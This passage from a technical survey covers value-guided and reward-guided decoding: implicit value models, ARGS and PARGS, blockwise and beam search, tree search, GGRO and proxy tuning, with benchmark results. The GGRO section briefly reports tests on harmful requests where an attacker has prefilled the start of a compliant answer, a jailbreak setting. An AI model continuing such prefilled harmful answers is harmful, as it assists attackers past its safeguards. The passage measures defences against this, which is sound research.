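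A fine-tuned model can also supply a value without any critic. Dividing the closed form of the tilted distribution π∗(y) by π_ref(y) and taking logarithms gives

ln( π∗(y) / π_ref(y) ) = λ r(y) − ln Z

The tuned model's log-probability ratio therefore recovers the reward, apart from the scale λ and a constant that is the same for all answers to one prompt. For a prefix, the tilted probability is π_ref(s) · W(s) / Z, and Z is W before any token. Writing ∅ for that empty prefix, the same steps give

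ln( π∗(s) / π_ref(s) ) = λ [ V_λ(s) − V_λ(∅) ]

Subtracting this expression for two successive prefixes leaves the ratio for a single token z:

ln( π∗(z | s) / π_ref(z | s) ) = λ [ V_λ(s, z) − V_λ(s) ]

In the toy case, tilting raises B's probability from 0.20 to 0.358. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 0.58, which equals 2 × (0.88 − 0.59), where 0.59 is the soft value before any token. A tuned model and its untuned original thus together contain an implicit value model, however the tuning reached π∗. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same identity during training. It replaces the reward in the loss for preference pairs with the scaled log-ratio, and Z cancels because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt.

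To steer a generator, the decoder multiplies each token's probability by the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the untuned model's. If the untuned model is the generator, this reproduces the tuned model, so the practical use is to apply the ratio from one pair of models to a different generator. Raising the ratio to a power adjusts the steering strength only approximately. In the toy case, squaring the ratio from a model tuned at λ = 1 gives B a probability of 0.39, whereas the tilted distribution at λ = 2 gives it 0.36.

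*Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this implicit value with one trained by regression on outcomes. Both guides were built from the smallest GPT-2 model and used to steer larger GPT-2 models towards positive film reviews and good summaries. When used to choose among chunks of several tokens, the trained value improved results more in both tasks. When used to adjust single tokens, the implicit value clearly helped with film reviews, while the trained value had little effect. One plausible reason is that a single token usually changes the expected outcome very little, so small prediction errors can hide the difference between two candidates. The implicit value comes from models whose training adjusts token probabilities directly. It requires no new training when a suitable pair of models is already public, but to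 adjust single tokens the guide must share the generator's vocabulary.

### Why reward models can fail on prefixes

ARGS, which Khanov, Burapacheep and Li introduced in 2024, avoids training a value model by using an existing reward model to score prefixes. At each step it takes the generator's most likely next tokens, appends each one separately to the prefix, and scores each result with the reward model, which was trained on finished answers. It then adds λ times this score to the token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total, or samples according to the totals.

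Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model trained only on finished answers can assign any scores to prefixes. The training loss compares the score of a preferred finished answer with that of a rejected one and does not include prefix scores. A model could therefore score every finished answer perfectly and give 0 to every prefix. ARGS would then leave the generator unguided until the last token.

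The theorem shows what the training loss permits, but a trained network may not behave so badly. It uses the same weights for prefixes and finished answers, so some of what it learned about finished answers may carry over to prefixes. In Rashid and colleagues' summarisation test, ARGS raised the average reward from −0.11 to 1.57. In English-to-German translation, it lowered the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 31.7 to 29.4, although each figure had an uncertainty of more than 3 points. *Merge and Guide* (2025) notes that reward models trained on complete responses tend to give lower and less accurate predictions for incomplete ones.

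Once tuning has fixed a model's distribution over finished answers, it has also fixed the log-probability ratio at every prefix, because the probability of a prefix is the sum of the probabilities of all its completions.

Rashid and colleagues' remedy, PARGS, trains the reward model on prefixes as well. It cuts both answers in a preference pair to the same length and assumes that the preferred answer also has the better opening, so every prefix in the data now receives a training signal. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two prefix scores is the log-odds that the preference data would favor an answer continuing the first prefix over one continuing the second. On summaries, the average reward rose to 2.36, slightly above best-of-10's 2.2. On UltraFeedback, a collection of varied instructions, PARGS scored 0.21, above ARGS's 0.01 but far below best-of-10's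 1.15.

The first of two remaining problems is that the scores depend on which continuations are in the dataset. Rashid and colleagues' 2025 paper gives an example with three comparisons. The best answer beats a middling one, and the middling one beats two poor answers that begin with the same words as the best. Answers with that shared opening lose two of the three comparisons, so the opening scores below the middling answer's opening, even though the best answer has to begin with it. The low score might be fair if the generator usually continued that opening badly, but PARGS uses the frequencies in the dataset regardless of how the generator would continue.

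Training separately at each length also does not make the scores consistent with one another. An exact weight W must equal its average one token later, but the PARGS loss does not enforce this. The 2024 paper proves that the resulting token probabilities are proportional to a ratio of two different tilted distributions, one for prefixes of the current length and one for prefixes a token shorter. PARGS therefore does not generally sample from a single tilted distribution over finished answers.

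It is less clear how much these flaws matter in practice. In the 2024 summarisation test, expected-reward guidance scored 0.32, far below ARGS, despite its sounder definition. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite order on the same kind of summaries when the guide chose among blocks of text. ARGS scored 3.55 and a value trained on outcomes scored 4.05, compared with 3.2 for the unguided model. The two tests used different generators, guides and decoding methods, so the quality of a value definition alone does not predict which system will do better.

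### When steering changes the text

A value model trained on the generator's own answers learns most about the prefixes that the generator often writes, but steering shifts the generator toward other prefixes. If a kind of opening appears in one in a thousand training answers and steering raises that to one in ten, a tenth of the steered answers depend on predictions that the value model learned from a thousandth of its data.

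Errors in the value model's predictions matter more when guidance is strong. Einbinder and colleagues show that if every predicted value is within η of the true one, the errors can shift the probability of any set of next tokens by at most tanh(λη/2) when steering by exp(λV). With errors of up to 0.1, this bound is about 0.10 at λ = 2 and 0.46 at λ = 10. It covers only a single token, so the shift in the probability of a whole answer can be larger.

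Two methods from 2025 address the mismatch by collecting new training text with the current value model switched on. Zhou and colleagues let the steered system write up to a random point, then switch the value model off, let the generator finish alone, and record the reward. They add these examples to the earlier data, retrain the value model and repeat. The prefixes then resemble those the value model will score in use, while the labels still describe the generator's own continuations, as the formula for the soft value requires. A second round raised validation accuracy from 82.3 to 83.5 percent on GSM8K and from 67.4 to 68.5 percent on MATH. Further rounds brought no major improvement.

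Liu, Li and colleagues' method, Iterative Value Refinement, keeps the guide on until the answer ends:

1. Draw four answers per prompt from the generator, score them and train a value model by regression.
2. Steer the generator with that value model to produce new answers.
3. Score the new answers, train the value model on them, and repeat.

This changes what the labels mean as well as which prefixes are chosen. From the second round, the value model learns how well the steered system will finish. In the toy case, if the guide steers every later token exactly at λ = 2, the new labels average 0.71 after A and 0.96 after B, compared with 0.25 and 0.75 in the first round. These values include the benefit of later steering but no penalty for the drift it causes, so they are not soft values, and using them does not generally reproduce the tilted distribution at the chosen λ. Liu and colleagues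 support the method with an informal argument about coverage, that each round's answers lie closer to those an ideal guide would produce.

The gains from further rounds depended on the task. In a dialogue test that compared blocks of text, one round with four answers per prompt gave an average reward of about 2.8, a second round raised it to 3.1 and a third to 3.15. In summarisation, the second round added only 0.05. These averages come from the same reward models that supplied the training labels, so they measure the proxy reward. As a separate check, GPT-4 compared the dialogue answers with the unguided model's. It preferred the iterative method's answers 77.5 percent of the time, against 64.9 percent for the value model trained by ordinary regression.

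Each extra round requires new answers and further training, so training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Like best-of-n, the method cannot find good answers entirely outside the generator's usual output, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

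## Using the value while the answer is being written

A decoder can apply a value model after every token or only after a long block of text, and it can keep one continuation or several. These choices determine what the procedure optimises, how much text it discards, and how small a difference in value the value model must estimate correctly.

### Four procedures

Token reweighting, the rule from the previous section, makes the smallest adjustments. After each prefix s, the decoder samples the next token z with probability proportional to π_ref(z | s) · exp(λV(s, z)). If V is the expected reward, this optimises each token on its own, and if V is the exact soft value, it reproduces the tilted distribution. Running the guide separately on each extended prefix would be very slow, because a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens. Mudgal and colleagues use a guide that outputs values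 for all possible next tokens at once, much as a language model outputs logits, so each token takes one call to the guide. Alternatively, the decoder can use rejection sampling, in which it draws tokens from the generator and accepts each with probability proportional to its multiplier, exp(λV(s, z)), until it accepts one.

Blockwise guidance makes fewer and larger choices:

1. The generator writes K independent continuations of M tokens each.
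2. The value model scores the prefix with each continuation added, and the decoder keeps the one with the highest score.
3. The process repeats from the longer prefix until the chosen continuation ends the answer.

Each round keeps the highest-value sample of K, so K and M control the steering strength instead of λ. If M covers the whole answer, the procedure is best-of-n. As with best-of-n, each block adds at most ln K − (K − 1)/K nats of divergence, and Mudgal and colleagues multiply this by the number of blocks to bound the divergence of the whole answer.

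In the toy case, the first token is one block and the rest of the answer is the next. With K = 4, blockwise guidance gives a good answer with probability 0.868, compared with 0.821 for best-of-4, and the generator writes the same amount of text in both. Blockwise guidance has a divergence of 0.69 nats, whereas the tilted distribution reaches the same mean reward at 0.58 nats. Blockwise guidance diverges more than necessary because it opens with B 59 percent of the time, more often than the tilted distribution does at any strength.

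Beam search keeps several partial answers at once. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use a version with a budget of N blocks per round:

1. The generator writes N opening blocks.
2. The decoder keeps the N/w partial answers with the highest values.
3. The generator writes w continuations of each, which again makes N blocks, and the selection repeats until every remaining answer is complete.

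If w equals N, only one partial answer survives each round, and beam search becomes blockwise guidance.

Beam search selects for high values, which lead to high rewards only if the value predicts the right quantity. Rohatgi and colleagues note that if V were the reward of the best possible completion, a single beam would find the best answer. But when V is the expected reward, beam search can fail even if every value is exact. In their example, answers consist of H binary tokens, and the generator gives every answer the same probability. An answer that starts with 1 gets a tiny reward of 2^(1−H/2). An answer that starts with 0 gets a reward of 1 if its second half is all zeros, and 0 otherwise.

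For H = 20, the expected reward is about 0.002 if the answer opens with 1 and half that if it opens with 0, and neither value changes before the halfway point. By then, beam search with 512 or fewer beams has discarded every answer that opens with 0, and it ends with a reward of 0.002. Sampling each answer in proportion to its original probability times its reward gets about one third on average. In other problems, beam search gets a higher reward than sampling.

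Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) explores several continuations before it commits to a token. Liu, Cohen and colleagues call their version PPO-MCTS, because it uses a PPO-tuned language model and its critic. Before each token, the decoder runs a fixed number of simulations. Each simulation has four stages:

1. Starting from the current prefix, follow the tree to a prefix that the search has not yet explored. At each prefix s on the way, choose the token z with the highest Q(s, z) + c · π(z | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, z)).
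2. Add the language model's k most likely next tokens as new branches.
3. Score the new prefix with the critic, or with the actual reward if the answer is complete.
4. Update the averages and visit counts on the path back to the current prefix.

In the formula, Q is the current estimate of the return after choosing z, π is the tuned model's probability, and N counts visits. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours likely tokens that it has rarely tried. After the last simulation, the decoder either takes the most visited token or samples one according to the visit counts. The search therefore aims for a high average return, which in PPO-MCTS includes a penalty for drift at every token, because PPO trained the critic with that penalty.

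Standard tree search gives new branches a starting value of zero. A PPO critic's values can be in the tens, so an untried branch could score far below one the search has already visited. In early experiments, this made the search always follow the same path. Liu and colleagues fixed the problem by starting each new branch at its parent's value.

### Why choosing early can save so much work

Suppose an answer takes H steps, the generator chooses between two equally likely options at each step, and only one complete sequence is correct. Sampling whole answers takes 2^H attempts on average to find the correct one. For H = 20, that is about a million answers, or 21 million steps. With exact values, a decoder can reject a wrong option immediately, so it needs an average of two draws per step, or 40 draws in total. The target distribution makes the correct answer 2^H times as likely as the generator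 does, but only doubles the probability of each correct step.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove a general version of this comparison. For rejection sampling on complete answers, the number of draws grows with the largest factor by which the target raises any answer's probability. For step-by-step rejection sampling with exact values W, where a step can be a single token or a longer chunk, it grows with the largest factor for any single step, multiplied by the number of steps and a logarithmic term. The largest factor for a step is never larger than the one for a whole answer, and it can be as small as 2 when the factor for the whole answer is 2^H.

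The saving doesn't include the computation needed to learn the values. In the example with 20 steps, the value after the correct first step is 2^−19, because the generator still has 19 choices to guess, and the value after the wrong one is 0. A value model trained on sampled completions would need about half a million completions of the correct first step to get one success. Unless it can generalise from easier problems, training it takes the exponential amount of computation that was saved during decoding.

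Some tasks avoid this problem because failures show early. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the generator chooses among the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and any answer that contains c fails. Getting a valid 50-letter answer by sampling whole answers takes about 640 million attempts. Sampling step by step takes 75 draws on average, and the guide only has to recognise c. In mathematical reasoning, an arithmetic mistake is visible as soon as it appears, but a poor choice of method may not show until thousands of tokens later.

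### Tests on length, helpfulness and summaries

*Controlled Decoding* (Mudgal et al., released 2023, published 2024) compared token reweighting and blockwise guidance with best-of-n and with fine-tuning by PPO, DPO and IPO, a relative of DPO with additional regularisation. Mudgal and colleagues used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google language model, as the main generator and fine-tuned the guide from the same model.

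In the first task, the reward was the logarithm of a reply's length. Length can be measured exactly, so the test excludes errors in the reward, although long replies are not valuable in themselves. Blockwise guidance with K = 6 produced about the same length and divergence as best-of-50. The bound on divergence suggests why six candidates could be enough. It allows about 0.96 nats per block, so three blocks allow 2.88 nats, close to the 2.93 for best-of-50. Token reweighting achieved a better trade-off between length and divergence than the fine-tuned models, and blockwise guidance did better than both.

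The blockwise result depended on how Mudgal and colleagues trained the value model. CD-Q, which learns from its own predictions at the next step, matched best-of-n. CD-FUDGE, which learns from sampled outcomes, worked well with token reweighting but did much worse with blocks. Its length predictions were noisier, which they suspect was the reason. Choosing the highest of several noisy values tends to select the block whose value the model has overestimated most.

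For helpfulness and harmlessness, the reward model was trained on human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, judged whether the steered answers were better than the unguided generator's. Token reweighting improved the answers only a little. Blockwise guidance improved them substantially and did much better than PPO and IPO at the same divergence, but it did not match best-of-n. On summaries of Reddit posts, blockwise guidance also beat IPO but fell short of best-of-n.

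One likely reason is that the value models guiding decoding were less accurate than the reward model. On test pairs of finished answers from the preference data, the reward model picked the answer people preferred 70.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.1 percent for CD-Q and 62.9 percent for CD-FUDGE. Guessing would give 50 percent. Mudgal and colleagues attribute the gap to noisy training data. Best-of-n therefore had both a more accurate scorer and complete answers to score, and the experiments do not separate these two advantages.

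Shorter blocks gave lower win rates at the same measured divergence. The experiments used blocks of at most 32 tokens, because longer blocks would have lost the efficiency gain over best-of-n. Part of the effect may come from how divergence was measured. The figure for blockwise guidance is an upper bound that grows with the number of blocks, and it can be very loose when the generator gives most of the probability to one or two continuations, as it often does over a few tokens. The true divergence for short blocks may therefore be lower than the curves show.

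Other experiments tested how easily users could change the steering:

- Adding a second value: Steering for helpfulness alone made replies longer. Combining the helpfulness value with a penalty for length kept replies at their original length but lowered the win rate, so length may have contributed to the original gain. Changing the weights of the two values required no new training.
- Changing the generator: The CD-Q guides also steered larger PaLM 2 models without retraining, PaLM 2-S for length and PaLM 2-XS for helpfulness. In both tests they performed about as well as best-of-n. The helpfulness result is surprising, because the same approach had fallen short of best-of-n with the generator that the guide was trained for.
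- Starting from a tuned model: Blockwise guidance with K = 8 on a DPO-tuned model gave about the same win rate and divergence as K = 32 on the original. The total divergence was about 5 nats, half of it from DPO and half from the guide.

They also compared methods that generated equal amounts of text. For length, blockwise guidance on the original generator beat best-of-n on a DPO-tuned model with 4, 8 and 16 candidates, and the gap widened as the number of candidates grew. For helpfulness, the two methods performed about equally when both used a DPO-tuned model and four candidates. However, blockwise guidance can show the user text after each block, whereas best-of-n has to finish every candidate first.

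### Long chains of reasoning

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, so a bad start wastes much more text than in a short chat. The working is also difficult to divide into steps. Wang and colleagues studied models whose responses typically contain hundreds of line breaks, many in the middle of a thought, so they trained a value model that can score a prefix ending at any token.

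The training data came from about 45,000 mathematics problems, each with 14 solutions from DeepSeek reasoning models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each solution was cut at four random points, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model completed it from each point. After problems with no successful completion were removed, 2.5 million examples remained. The guide, also with 1.5 billion parameters, learned to predict whether a completion would be correct, incorrect or too long, and the predicted chance of a correct one served as the value. The larger models made the prefixes more varied, but the value always estimated the smallest model's chance of completing them correctly.

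The search used blocks of 4,096 tokens and two continuations of each partial answer. Answers could be at most 16,384 tokens long, or four blocks. With larger budgets, the system ran several independent searches and took a majority vote over all the finished answers, weighting each by its value.

They tested the system on 120 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and HMMT, two American school competitions. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers. The budget is the number of full answers that each multi-sample method could generate.

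| Generator | Budget | Single attempt | Majority voting | Value-Guided Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 256 | 19.4 | 39.7 | 45.7 |
| 7 billion | 128 | 38.2 | 50.5 | 56.4 |
| 14 billion | 64 | 49.8 | 59.6 | 61.0 |

Only part of the gain came from steering the text. With the smallest generator, a weighted vote over independently written answers scored 43.2 percent. Weighting the vote therefore accounts for 3.5 of the 6 points gained over majority voting, and choosing among blocks accounts for the other 2.5. That 2.5 is imprecise because the uncertainties are 1.0 point for the search and 1.4 for the weighted vote. But when Wang and colleagues selected blocks at random and kept the weighted vote, accuracy was lower across the budgets they tested, which suggests that choosing blocks by value does help.

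A weighted vote chose the final answer more accurately than best-of-n at every budget. Choosing among blocks no longer helped if the search ended by returning the single answer with the highest value. This may be because the search produces more correct answers, but the guide still gives some wrong ones very high values. A vote reduces the influence of any one such error. The smallest generator solved 63.9 percent of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, so choosing the final answer perfectly would have added another 18 points.

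The quality of the guide also mattered more than its size. Two existing 7-billion-parameter process reward models scored 40.2 and 41.6 percent in the same search with the smallest generator. A 1.5-billion-parameter reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on pairs of complete answers from their own data scored 42.3 percent. They suspect that the larger guides did worse because their training data didn't resemble such long reasoning.

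The advantage over majority voting shrank to 1.4 points with the largest generator. On AIME 2025, the search scored 59.6 percent, below majority voting's 67.0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model's reasoning differed too much from the completions the guide had learned from.

### Block length and the cost of scoring

Wang and colleagues tried blocks from 16 to 16,384 tokens on AIME 2024. The best length was 4,096 tokens at all three budgets they tested, and accuracy fell with shorter blocks. At 16,384 tokens, a block contains the whole answer, so the guide cannot correct the answer while it is being written.

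A simple calculation suggests why very short blocks work badly. As the generator writes, the true chance of success, V, rises and falls until it reaches 0 or 1. Because V is an average over the generator's own continuations, its changes from block to block are uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of the final outcome. That total is 0.25 for a problem with a 50 percent chance of success. If the variance is spread evenly over four blocks, V typically changes by 0.25 per block, but over 1,024 blocks of 16 tokens, it typically changes by only 0.016. A guide with errors of about 0.1 could rank the long blocks reasonably well, but its ranking of the short ones would be mostly random unless its errors were nearly the same for all candidates with a shared prefix.

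The same reasoning is consistent with the weak results of token reweighting on helpfulness. It also suggests that the best block length depends on how accurate the guide is and how quickly the chance of success changes, so a block length that works well for mathematics may not suit another task.

Longer blocks require fewer calls to the guide, and Wang and colleagues estimate that these calls add almost no computation. By their count, the smallest generator uses about 49 trillion arithmetic operations to write an answer of maximum length, and scoring it four times adds 12 billion, or 0.024 percent. This estimate counts each score as processing one token, but the guide has to read every token in a block to score it. Reading the full answer takes the guide another 49 trillion operations, by the same rule of two operations per parameter per token. That doubles the total for the smallest generator,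 and adds about a fifth for the 7-billion-parameter model and a tenth for the 14-billion one. Reading is still much faster than writing, because the guide can process all the tokens of a block in parallel.

The search matched the accuracy of majority voting with a substantially smaller budget. For the smallest generator, this saves operations only if the search needs fewer than about half as many answers as majority voting. The search also shortened the average answer from 12,793 tokens to 11,219. Without guidance, up to half of the small model's attempts reached the length limit, often before giving a result.

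### Looking ahead before each token

PPO-MCTS searches much more finely, running 50 simulations for every token in its main setting. Liu and colleagues tested it on PPO-tuned models, so the gains come on top of fine-tuning. When the task was to continue a negative text in a positive tone, sampling succeeded 52 percent of the time and tree search 87 percent. For the reverse task, the rate rose from 65 to 91 percent. On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the average toxicity of the worst of 25 continuations fell by 34 percent.

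The effects on other tasks were smaller. When the model wrote background knowledge for a question-answering system, the system's accuracy rose from 58.7 to 59.1 percent. In a chatbot test, the average reward increased from 1.72 to 1.75, and people preferred the new answers slightly more often.

Best-of-50 hardly changed the success rate in the sentiment tests. This is strange because about half of all samples succeed, so a scorer that could detect the right tone should usually have picked a suitable answer from 50. For best-of-50, Liu and colleagues used the critic to choose among finished answers, whereas their tree search used the actual reward whenever it completed an answer. The comparison therefore understates what best-of-n could do with a good reward model.

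Replacing either the tree search or the critic lowered the chatbot reward below that of plain sampling. Without the tree search, the method made a shortlist of likely tokens and chose among them using only the critic's values, whereas token reweighting also uses the generator's probabilities at this step. This reduced the reward to 0.89, far below the baseline. Keeping the tree search but using the reward model in place of the critic gave a reward of 1.70, which was only slightly below it.

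The search also lowered quality in some respects. In the positive sentiment test, people found the tree-search texts more fluent but less often on topic. In the negative test, they rated the tree-search texts lower on both. If the language model and critic are the same size, decoding is about 100 times slower by a simple estimate, though the search can reuse part of each tree for the next token.

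*ReST-RL* (2025) compares a later form of value-guided tree search with several alternatives, including best-of-n and a tree search guided by a reward model for finished answers. Each method could check up to 100 candidates. Value-guided search beat the strongest alternative by 8.3 to 11.2 percent on four generators. The shared limit makes this a fair test of how well each method used its candidates, but some candidates take more compute to produce than others.

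### Using gradients to propose tokens

All these procedures work with continuations that the generator proposes. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* describes GGRO, a method that also uses the reward model to propose tokens. GGRO intervenes when the generator's next-token probabilities are widely spread, a sign that the generator is uncertain. It uses the reward model's gradient to estimate how each possible token would change the reward, then inserts the most promising token. The generator continues from there until its probabilities are widely spread again. GGRO repeats this process a few times for the same segment and keeps the version with the highest reward.

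The largest gains came on harmful requests in which an attacker had already written the beginning of a compliant answer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied in 54.0 percent of these cases. Best-of-64 reduced this to 34.3 percent, a beam search over chunks of text to 34.9, and GGRO to 26.2. In a separate comparison, sampling the segments without gradients raised GGRO's rate from 26.0 to 38.0 percent, so the inserted tokens accounted for much of the reduction. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, GGRO scored 54.0 percent, compared with 52.5 for best-of-64 and 44.1 without guidance.

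With a smaller generator and a weaker reward model, GGRO lowered the compliance rate only from 67.8 to 59.4 percent, and another segment-based method reached 60.5 percent. GGRO was faster than best-of-64 on long answers, taking 367 minutes rather than 1,293 for 100 MMLU-Pro questions. On short dialogue it was slower, taking 252 minutes rather than 201. Unlike the other methods, GGRO needs access to the reward model's internal calculations, because it uses a gradient, which a score alone does not provide.

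## When the guide is weaker than the generator

Most guides are smaller than the generators they steer, because small models take less compute to train and a decoder may have to run the guide thousands of times for one answer. But a small model usually writes worse answers than a large one, so it is not obvious why its scores should improve the large model's answers.

A guide can be weak because it has few parameters, because it does worse than the generator when it attempts the task alone, or because it is badly calibrated, meaning that its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. A guide can have one of these weaknesses without the others. A small model trained on arithmetic can beat a much larger one without that training, and a guide that does poorly on the task alone can still help if it is confident only when it is right.

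### The argument for a weak guide

The argument has three premises:

- Judging an answer is easier than writing one, so a model that could not write a good answer may still recognise it.
- The generator already gives good answers some probability, so the guide only has to pick them out.
- The guide's errors do not line up with the generator's, so the bad answers that the generator tends to write are not the ones that the guide overrates.

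*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a robotics paper, proves that a guide can help under favourable conditions if it is right more than half the time. Suppose the guide labels each option good or bad, and is equally likely to be right about good options and bad ones. Choosing an option it labels good then beats choosing at random. For example, if 80 percent of the generator's answers are correct and the guide is right 60 percent of the time, 86 percent of the answers it accepts are correct.

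The result assumes that the guide is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers. Suppose it accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 95 percent of wrong ones, because the wrong ones are unusually persuasive. Its overall accuracy rises to 73 percent, but only 79 percent of the answers it accepts are correct, slightly fewer than without a guide. A useful guide must accept correct answers more often than wrong ones, which good overall accuracy doesn't guarantee.

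Wrong answers become more persuasive as generators improve. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had a range of language models judge answers from weaker and stronger generators. With stronger generators, the judges accepted nearly all the correct answers but caught fewer of the wrong ones, in all three domains and for nearly every judge. Weak generators often contradict themselves, which is easy to notice. A strong generator that makes an early mistake tends to reason consistently from it, so the solution looks sound. Judging an answer may still be easier than writing one, but it gets harder as the generator gets stronger, which is when a developer would want to use a weaker guide.

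Evidence from training points the same way. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a language model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained on scores from another model, the judge. Training the judge to score answers brought no improvement over prompting it when it also had 1.7 billion parameters, but did help when it had 32 billion. Large judges also did better when they were trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter model's own answers than on answers from a weaker or stronger model. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives a reason to expect this when one model both writes and judges: the answers it produces most easily may also be the ones it overrates most. A guide can therefore look well calibrated on a standard test set and still be overconfident about the generator's answers. A small guide from the generator's own model family might have a milder form of the same problem.

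The premise that the generator already gives good answers some probability has better support, at least where the goal is a helpful or harmless reply. Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun is Half Done*, took more than 700 prompts with a good answer to each and kept the first 100 tokens of every answer. Untuned generators then wrote nine other openings for each prompt. The generators gave the good opening about average probability among the ten, but the opening strongly affected the full answer's reward. The rest of a good answer also became much more likely once its first tokens were in place. For such prompts, the generator mostly needs help with the start of its answer. On a hard mathematics problem, though, the generator may almost never find the right method.

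### Proxy tuning

Some weak guides don't judge answers at all. Proxy tuning steers a large generator with the implicit value model contained in a small tuned model and its untuned original. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) calls the technique emulated fine-tuning, and reports that it recovers most of the gain in factual accuracy from fine-tuning the large model itself. If π⁺ is the small tuned model and π⁻ the small untuned one, the decoder computes

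ln π(z | s) = ln π_ref(z | s) + ln π⁺(z | s) − ln π⁻(z | s) + constant

for each candidate token z after the prefix s. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and tuning raised the small model's probability for one of them from 0.10 to 0.40. The decoder multiplies the large model's probability for that token by 4 and for the other by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. If the large model gave the token a probability of 0.20, it now gets 0.60. The method assumes that tuning the large model would have changed its probabilities by similar factors.

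*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) used pairs of 7-billion-parameter models to steer an untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The table shows win rates for open-ended instructions and the percentage of correct answers for the other tasks. A coding problem counts as solved if at least one of ten attempts works.

| Task | 70B untuned | 7B tuned | 70B steered by the 7B pair | 70B tuned directly |
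|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| School word problems, chat-tuned guide | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| School word problems, guide tuned on the task | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 |
| Trivia, guide tuned on the task | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Python functions, code-tuned guide | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| Data-science code, code-tuned guide | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

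Liu and colleagues calculate that proxy tuning with the chat-tuned pair closed an average of 88 percent of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned 70-billion-parameter models. Results varied widely across the five measures. Proxy tuning closed only 53 percent of the gap on word problems, but it did better than direct tuning on open-ended questions about common misconceptions, where 85.1 percent of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 79.6 percent for direct tuning. Liu and colleagues suggest that proxy tuning may preserve knowledge that direct tuning damages.

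Despite its size, the small tuned model beat the untuned 70-billion-parameter model on every task in the table. The more demanding comparison is therefore between the steered large model and the small tuned model alone. On word problems, the steered model scored 9 points higher with the chat-tuned guide and 13 points higher with the task-tuned one. On code, it scored 2 points higher in one test and 3 points lower in the other. Liu and colleagues explain the code results by regrouping the formula as the small tuned model plus the difference between the two untuned models. That difference represents what the larger model learned from general text, which may add little once a small model has specialised in code.

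Proxy tuning also depends less than best-of-n on what the generator would write unaided. In the word-problem test, the training answers all placed the result after four hash signs, a format that only the small tuned model had learned. More than 99.7 percent of the steered answers used it. Best-of-n could have returned an answer in that format only if the generator had produced one by chance.

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes the need for a shared vocabulary by converting each model's predictions into next-byte probabilities. Using this method, a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the steered model beat both Llama 3.1 alone and the tuned OLMo 2 model.

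Later tests extended the idea to larger differences in size and to reasoning. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, used a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters to steer Qwen2.5-32B, which is 21 times larger and had no training in long reasoning. Steering raised the generator's scores on six benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding by a relative 21.5 percent, or 24.2 percent when the guide was also trained to correct the generator's errors. Here too, the guide had a skill that the generator lacked. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) reports a small preliminary test in which a tuned 0.6-billion-parameter model steered a 1.7-billion-parameter model on problems that a tuned model of the larger size had failed. Steering did better than simply trying again on code reasoning, but worse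 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

*LLMdoctor* (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter guide to steer a 70-billion-parameter model token by token, and this matched direct tuning. The steered model won 82.5 percent of comparisons, and a version tuned with DPO won 82.0 percent. However, the opponent was a 7-billion-parameter model, which is easy for any 70-billion-parameter model to beat.

### Weak-to-strong search

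Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, tested guides that were clearly worse than the generator. They too used a small tuned model (π⁺) and its untuned original (π⁻), but only to score text that the large model had written. Their chunk-level beam search extends answers in blocks of text and ranks the partial answers by ln π⁺ − ln π⁻, computed over the whole text so far. Because the small models only score text, their vocabulary can differ from the generator's, and the generator can be a model available only through a text interface.

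If tuning has reached its optimum, the score equals the soft value of the prefix, apart from a scale and a constant. This soft value is for the small untuned model, because tuning started from that model, so it measures how well the small model could finish under steering. A large generator might finish well from a prefix where the small model would fail, and the score does not reflect this.

The main test used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with its own. Two pairs of existing 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and Tulu, served as guides. The table gives win rates in percent, adjusted for answer length. Best-of-4 used the same scores as the search, and both methods generated four candidates at a time.

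| Generator | Guide | Tuned guide alone | Generator alone | Best-of-4 | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Zephyr | 13.2 | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Tulu | 9.5 | 34.4 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Zephyr | 13.2 | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Tulu | 9.5 | 16.0 | 18.6 | 19.8 |

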